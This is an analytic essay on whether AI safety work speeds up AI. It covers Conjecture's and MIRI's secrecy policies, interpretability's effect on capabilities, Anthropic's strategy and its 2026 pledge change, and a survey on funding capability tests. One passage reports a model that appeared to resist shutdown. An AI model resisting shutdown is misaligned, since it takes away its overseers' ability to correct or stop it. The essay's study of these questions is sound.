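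Conjecture would fire anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case a colleague would decide. The company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes and encouraged people to report them quickly. It also warned staff about the editing history in Google Docs and about bragging to romantic interests.

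Conjecture justified all this with a calculation. If 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

Conjecture's calculation assumes that each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's. In a real company, people share habits and managers, so leaks probably cluster, which makes it more likely that nobody leaks. In the extreme case, where either everyone keeps quiet or everyone talks, the chance that the secret is kept rises from 21% to 95%. But the calculation still supports short access lists. If only five people know a secret and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that it stays secret is 77% even if leaks are independent.

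A commenter from Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, thought the process for relaxing secrecy would be too slow. Everyone on a secret project, plus the coordinator, had to agree before it could become private. Making a private project public required the agreement of everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The commenter expected that consulting the outsiders would by itself stretch a decision from days to months, and preferred to make one person responsible for each decision. Another reader pointed out that the rules on a secret became harder to relax as more people learned it, because each of them had a veto.

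The Lightcone commenter also worried that if Leahy was the only person who knew everything, he would have nobody to discuss the company's overall strategy with. The commenter suggested letting a second person know all the secrets, which would help with strategy and reduce the risk that one person's bad judgment goes unchecked.

A bigger gap is that the policy hardly explains how to tell whether an idea is dangerous. It details who decides and what paperwork they need, but its only guidance on recognizing danger is the five examples, all about training networks faster. Otherwise, the coordinator and the project's leader have to judge for themselves. Interpretability findings often fall outside those examples. The induction-head study contained no faster way to train anything, and it's hard to see how an employee could have used the examples to predict H3.

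One reader asked Conjecture for an update in six months, but noted that it might be hard to give one without leaking something. Outsiders can't easily judge a secrecy policy, because they can see the leaks but not the secrets a company has kept.

### MIRI's secrecy, and ideas that others will find anyway

MIRI had gone further in 2018, when it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), an essay against this sort of withdrawal, quotes an insider who later thought MIRI had been "overly cautious with infosec". MIRI feared that Soares and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. If they talked to other alignment researchers, that way of thinking would spread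 to those researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up AI. The insider thought MIRI had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

That seems right. For the harm to happen, the way of thinking had to be useful for building AI, other people had to pick it up from conversation, and OpenAI had to lack anything equivalent. The downside of secrecy was more certain, because colleagues who might have corrected or extended MIRI's ideas never heard them. Still, this is hard for outsiders to judge. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who replied to the essay, said he couldn't tell who was right because he didn't know the secrets.

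Byrnes had a better argument for keeping some findings private. Suppose a safety researcher has an idea that, if true, people will have to discover on the way to AGI. Byrnes thought she shouldn't publish it, because somebody else eventually will. Until then she can keep thinking about it in private, and afterward she can discuss it freely. Christiano had argued that building RLHF did little harm because others would have built it anyway, while Byrnes used the same kind of fact as a reason to wait.

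The argument is strongest when the lack of the idea is what delays AGI. Suppose others would discover the idea in 2030 and AGI would follow in 2035. If the researcher publishes it in 2027, AGI arrives in 2032. Safety researchers get five years to work with the idea in either case, but publishing leaves them three fewer years for everything else. If something else is the obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, AGI arrives in 2035 regardless, and publishing gives safety researchers eight years with the idea instead of five. Byrnes's advice is therefore good for ideas that would clearly make AI more powerful, but much less convincing for ideas that mostly help people understand it.

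He didn't want a blanket rule. He published some things and held back others, and found these decisions "super annoying and stressful" because he would never know whether they were correct.

### What has happened since

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the field with several improvements. They include H3 and BASED, two language model designs that drew on induction heads, as well as better methods for steering a model from the inside and a change to image models that came from studying how they use spare tokens. He also credits careful study of transformers with better ways of representing word order, which helped make today's very long prompts possible.

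Potts works on interpretability and was defending it against people who think it's useless, so he had reason to count generously. He includes informal analysis by people trying to improve their own models, which would have happened regardless of safety research. Even so, he lists more examples than the two papers people were arguing about in 2023. H3 also had successors, including Mamba, which Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, developed with Albert Gu in 2023. Companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Interpretability deserves some credit for that, though probably a small share.

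Interpretability's record on safety is no more impressive. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o absurdly flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. Potts says that, as far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the network. Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025 about a model that seemed to resist being shut down. His team read the model's written reasoning, changed its instructions, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority.

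By then Nanda thought the field's most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what a model is thinking, was probably out of reach. He still expected partial understanding to be useful. If he's right, the danger Soares described is now less likely too, because Soares expected large capability gains only if the field was succeeding.

Leading researchers have kept publishing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, academia and nonprofits. The same year, Anthropic released *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which described what its researchers had found inside Claude, including how it writes rhyming verse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written about interpretability's commercial uses. Some decisions, such as those on mortgages, legally require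 an explanation, so companies can't easily use a model that nobody understands. Interpretability could open up those markets without raising any benchmark score, much as RLHF made chatbots easier to sell.

The labs may still be keeping their most useful findings to themselves. But that wouldn't be the secrecy Soares wanted, because a lab that hides a finding from its rivals can still use it to build a stronger model.

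## Do safety-minded lab jobs and public talk about timelines speed up AI?

Many safety researchers worked at frontier labs, and a few had founded one. Some safety researchers elsewhere thought these colleagues would do more good by leaving.

### The case for stopping alone

Bensinger set out Soares's version of this argument in December 2022, in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*. Soares thought that OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI groups at Google and Meta had nearly all of their effect through capabilities work, and that this effect was harmful. He thought Anthropic took the danger perhaps slightly more seriously than OpenAI and DeepMind did, but wanted it to pause as well. He agreed that more capable systems would teach researchers something about alignment. But researchers already had plenty of systems they didn't understand, and he expected them to have at most a few years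 to act once AGI arrived, which is too little time to invent a field from scratch.

Soares thought a pause could help even if not everyone joined it, because each person who chose not to shorten timelines gave humanity slightly more time. In his view, researchers who wouldn't stop could at least stop publishing their results, including the bare fact that something was possible.

How much a researcher slows a lab down by leaving depends on who takes over the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers leave over safety. If the lab can't replace them, it loses 10% of its output, or about five weeks of progress a year. If it finds replacements who are 95% as good, it loses 0.5%, or about two days a year. If the replacements come from another AI lab, that lab slows down too. Soares was probably right that leaving slows things down, but an estimate of how much could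 easily be off by a factor of 20.

In *Request* (May 2023), Soares asked people to stop advancing capabilities if they were doing it "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He exempted alignment researchers who sometimes advanced capabilities as a regrettable side effect. One commenter thought this made the request pointless, because anyone likely to read it would claim the exemption. Soares accepted that some people would rationalize, but said plenty of others were openly trying to advance capabilities, and he thought it was worth asking them to stop.

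A reader looking for work asked whether it was acceptable to build web pages for OpenAI, or to work on infrastructure at a lab some way behind the leaders. Someone replied that using existing models to make products was fine, but that building even web pages for a company advancing the frontier was not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was stricter about products because successful ones bring in the money that pays for the next model, and the evidence from ChatGPT supports his view.

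### Why Anthropic wanted frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the opposing case. The company argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers couldn't study them on small models. Some safety methods also need large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model can't do well. Researchers also needed to see how safety methods changed as models grew. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them would produce convincing evidence.

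Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because safety research at the frontier could speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. It divided its work into three kinds:

- **Capabilities:** making models better at tasks in general. Anthropic generally didn't publish this, because it didn't want to speed up progress.
- **Alignment capabilities:** new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF.
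- **Alignment science:** finding out whether those methods really work, including through interpretability.

The company said RLHF was safety research because its later methods would have been impossible without it. It also thought developers would have a reason to invest in alignment if it made models more valuable. That is plausible, but Habryka was worried about that same commercial value.

Anthropic's best evidence of restraint was its delay in releasing Claude. It trained the first version in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and deployed Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. If Anthropic had released Claude in June 2022, the public would have had a capable chatbot about five months before ChatGPT.

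When Anthropic posted the essay on LessWrong, several readers gave it credit for holding back Claude. One wasn't sure this had helped, because they had heard that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do. This reader gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Christiano and Habryka's estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI ranged from 1 to 16 weeks. Even if OpenAI would never have built ChatGPT otherwise, a 30% chance of having caused it works out to an expected speedup of between two days and five weeks. That is a lot for a product Anthropic hadn't released, but the reader's theory was only a guess.

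Another reader objected, more basically, that the prudent course was to stop and work out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4 before building anything larger. Anthropic expected larger models to surprise it, and its own research described models that went from almost no correct answers on three-digit addition to 80% after a slight increase in size. The reader worried that dangerous abilities could appear the same way. The essay had described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment would be, and the reader complained that Anthropic favored building bigger models in all three. In the pessimistic scenario the stated purpose was to sound the alarm, but Anthropic hadn't explained how that would work.

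An Anthropic researcher said that his colleagues, on average, considered the possible scenarios about equally likely. He thought a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario was "absolutely terrifying", but that the company could do the most good in scenarios where alignment was easier. He gave the example of work that might raise the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%. Even if that gain applied in only one of three scenarios, it would raise the overall chance by 3.3 percentage points. Using the figures from Soares's toy model, that would justify bringing AGI about 16 months closer. The case for Anthropic is therefore strong if its work makes that much difference, but a single company could hardly produce the whole gain.

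In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it never discussed incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, and that Anthropic hadn't explained why they would resist. He quoted Habryka, who said the plan relied on trusting the company's leaders, and that without that trust Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race. Anthropic's biggest early investor had been FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud in November 2022, and Habryka didn't think he was much better at judging the character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's.

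Anthropic also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader asked why the company had deployed Claude at all. Another recalled that a limited release had come about two months after FTX went bankrupt and a month before Google invested $300 million. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic needed the money. If it did, it was already under the pressure Matuschak described.

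### What happens if cautious people stay away?

In October 2023 a LessWrong user called 307th argued in *I Would Have Solved Alignment* that people worried about AI were doing damage by avoiding the field. 307th accepted that governments or groups of labs might usefully slow AI down, but objected to "individual withdrawal", where people who care about the risk refuse jobs, leave research unpublished or avoid investing in AI companies.

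When a worried researcher turns down a job at OpenAI, the lab still exists, but a smaller share of its staff is worried. In the example above, if 200 of the 1,000 researchers were worried at the start and the lab replaced the 100 who left with people who weren't, the share would fall from 20% to 10%, and the delay gained would be two days a year. 307th also pointed out that labs paid for a lot of alignment research when there were more qualified people than jobs, and that a lab is more likely to use safety research if its own engineers care about it.

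307th also argued that withdrawal deprives the cause of credible experts. Governments listen to people who have built AI, so if everyone who worries about it leaves, the remaining experts will agree that there is nothing to worry about. The essay's main example was a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023).

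Byrnes replied that all these drawbacks were real, but that the job determined whether they outweighed the harm. Byrnes thought someone who joins OpenAI to push for safety should keep checking what she is working on, whether she is actually pushing for safety, and whether her colleagues are changing her mind more than she is changing theirs. An investor should ask what would happen without him and whether he has any influence over the companies he funds. 307th thought most people would do better to stop worrying about timelines altogether. Byrnes called that a really bad plan, since some actions speed up AI a lot for very little benefit, and people have to consider the effect on timelines to notice them.

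Byrnes had the stronger argument in this exchange. 307th claimed that withdrawal was a bad trade on almost any view of how valuable extra time is, but never estimated how much time it would gain. In the comments, 307th also said that alignment probably wouldn't be that hard and that careful teams would probably be fine. Anyone who believes that will want careful people in the labs, but someone who thinks even careful labs are likely to fail has much less reason to staff them.

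Another commenter thought 307th had credibility backwards, because Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, eminent professors who warn about AI, are persuasive partly because no AI company pays them. 307th answered that both professors had earned their reputations by publishing AI research, which students worried about AI were now being told not to do. The commenter granted this but thought it would take decades to matter.

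Later events gave each of them some support. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's warning carried weight both because he had worked at a frontier lab and because he had given up the job.

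### Anthropic since 2023

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought it had promised not to push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor, believed this after talking to Amodei. So did Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build the best models it could for research but release only second-best ones. Claude and Claude 2 fitted that description. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said was ahead of its rivals. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority for a while, but not an explicit commitment.

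*Core views* contains no such promise. It says only that Anthropic would make every effort not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technologies, and would be "thoughtful" about showing off new abilities. But two well-informed people came away with the same specific impression, so Amodei most likely said something close to it. He may have been describing current plans rather than making a promise, a difference that matters a lot to someone deciding whether to invest or take a job.

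In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to tying the development of stronger models to safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months. This is some of the best evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete with it on safety.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. It is also nearly the opposite of Soares's claim that a single lab can help by stopping alone. A lab that accepts Anthropic's argument will have a reason to continue whenever it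 has a reckless competitor, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep.

Amodei has since asked everyone to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He defended having built the technology, arguing that refusing would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their systems.

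In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's newest model. Anthropic went public on November 19. It raised more than $81 billion, the most of any company in history, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

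The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, had released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Soares and Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, also signed. People with such different aims can't all have the same complaint, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether Anthropic has made AI more dangerous. The charge about the weakened pledge is accurate.

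These events largely bear out the 2023 warnings about incentives. A company that meant to stay near the frontier ended up at the front, and it gave up its most demanding promise when keeping it might have meant falling behind. It is harder to say how much this sped up AI. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round, later said that the founders could have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms. If he's right, safety-minded investors didn't speed up AI much by funding the company, but they also gained little influence over it.

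In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic looked great if its methods could solve the problems, and that things looked grim for everyone if they couldn't. 307th and Soares disagreed over a similar question, and Anthropic's commercial success doesn't settle it.

### Talking about short timelines

Saying that AGI is close may make listeners more careful, but it may also make them want to build it first. Suppose an investor expects to earn $100 million when AGI arrives, and discounts future money by 10% a year. If she thinks AGI is 30 years away, that money is worth about $6 million to her today. If someone persuades her that AGI is only ten years away, the money is worth about $39 million. A warning that AGI might kill her lowers that value only if she believes the warning too. A rival company may reason the same way and hurry.

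In a post quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, Soares said DeepMind had led the hype about AGI from around 2013 to 2016 and had then toned it down. He thought, for example, that it could have publicized AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft, far more. He guessed that this restraint was deliberate and praised it because it probably hurt DeepMind's own position. But such restraint lasts only until a competitor abandons it. Google and Anthropic both had unreleased chatbots in 2022 when OpenAI started the boom.

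Public warnings about AI can also speed it up. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone, had done more to accelerate it than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an obvious motive for teasing a prominent critic, but the DeepMind claim is well documented. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute.

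That happened in 2010, when an investor might never have heard of AGI. By 2023 investors had already learned most of what they needed to know from ChatGPT, and warnings had more effect on governments. Early that year, the White House press secretary laughed at a question about AI causing extinction. After the statement in May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the issue "very carefully". By 2026 some investors were complaining that warnings slowed the industry down. Fortune (2026) reported that one critic complained Amodei was fueling the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centers. Talking about short timelines probably sped up AI when few people believed in them. Now that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, one more warning is unlikely to attract much more money.

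### Cotra's survey on measuring capabilities

People can also learn how close AGI is from tests of what models can do. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, expected the tests she wanted to fund to shorten timelines. But she thought they were worth funding, because good tests would convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would let companies and governments set precautions that took effect when models reached a given level of capability.

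She was worried about the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with a project alone. Suppose a project is harmful and ten funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it's good. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. Such a mistake is much less likely if each funder asks the others first and stops if most object.

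Cotra therefore asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing the risk from AI, and 30 answered:

| View of the funding | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Habryka leaned positive, as long as the money paid for small training runs rather than, say, a $5 million run to train a language model on games. Soares had no idea. He feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for what to do when a test showed a model was dangerous.

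Cotra chose whom to ask, so the results don't represent AI researchers or the public. She only wanted to know whether most of her informed colleagues would want her to stop, and the results do answer that. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, 25 of the 47 she asked would still have been in favor. But many of them had read the same arguments and worked closely together, and Open Philanthropy funded much of their field. If they were wrong, they were probably wrong for the same reasons, so asking 30 people would not be much better than asking a few.

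The survey also couldn't measure how much the tests would speed up AI. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had checked whether GPT-4 could act on its own, and OpenAI described the work when it released the model. One commenter on Soares's request thought this might have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 pursue a goal by repeatedly giving itself instructions, but they put the speed-up at no more than a few weeks because other programmers were already building similar tools.
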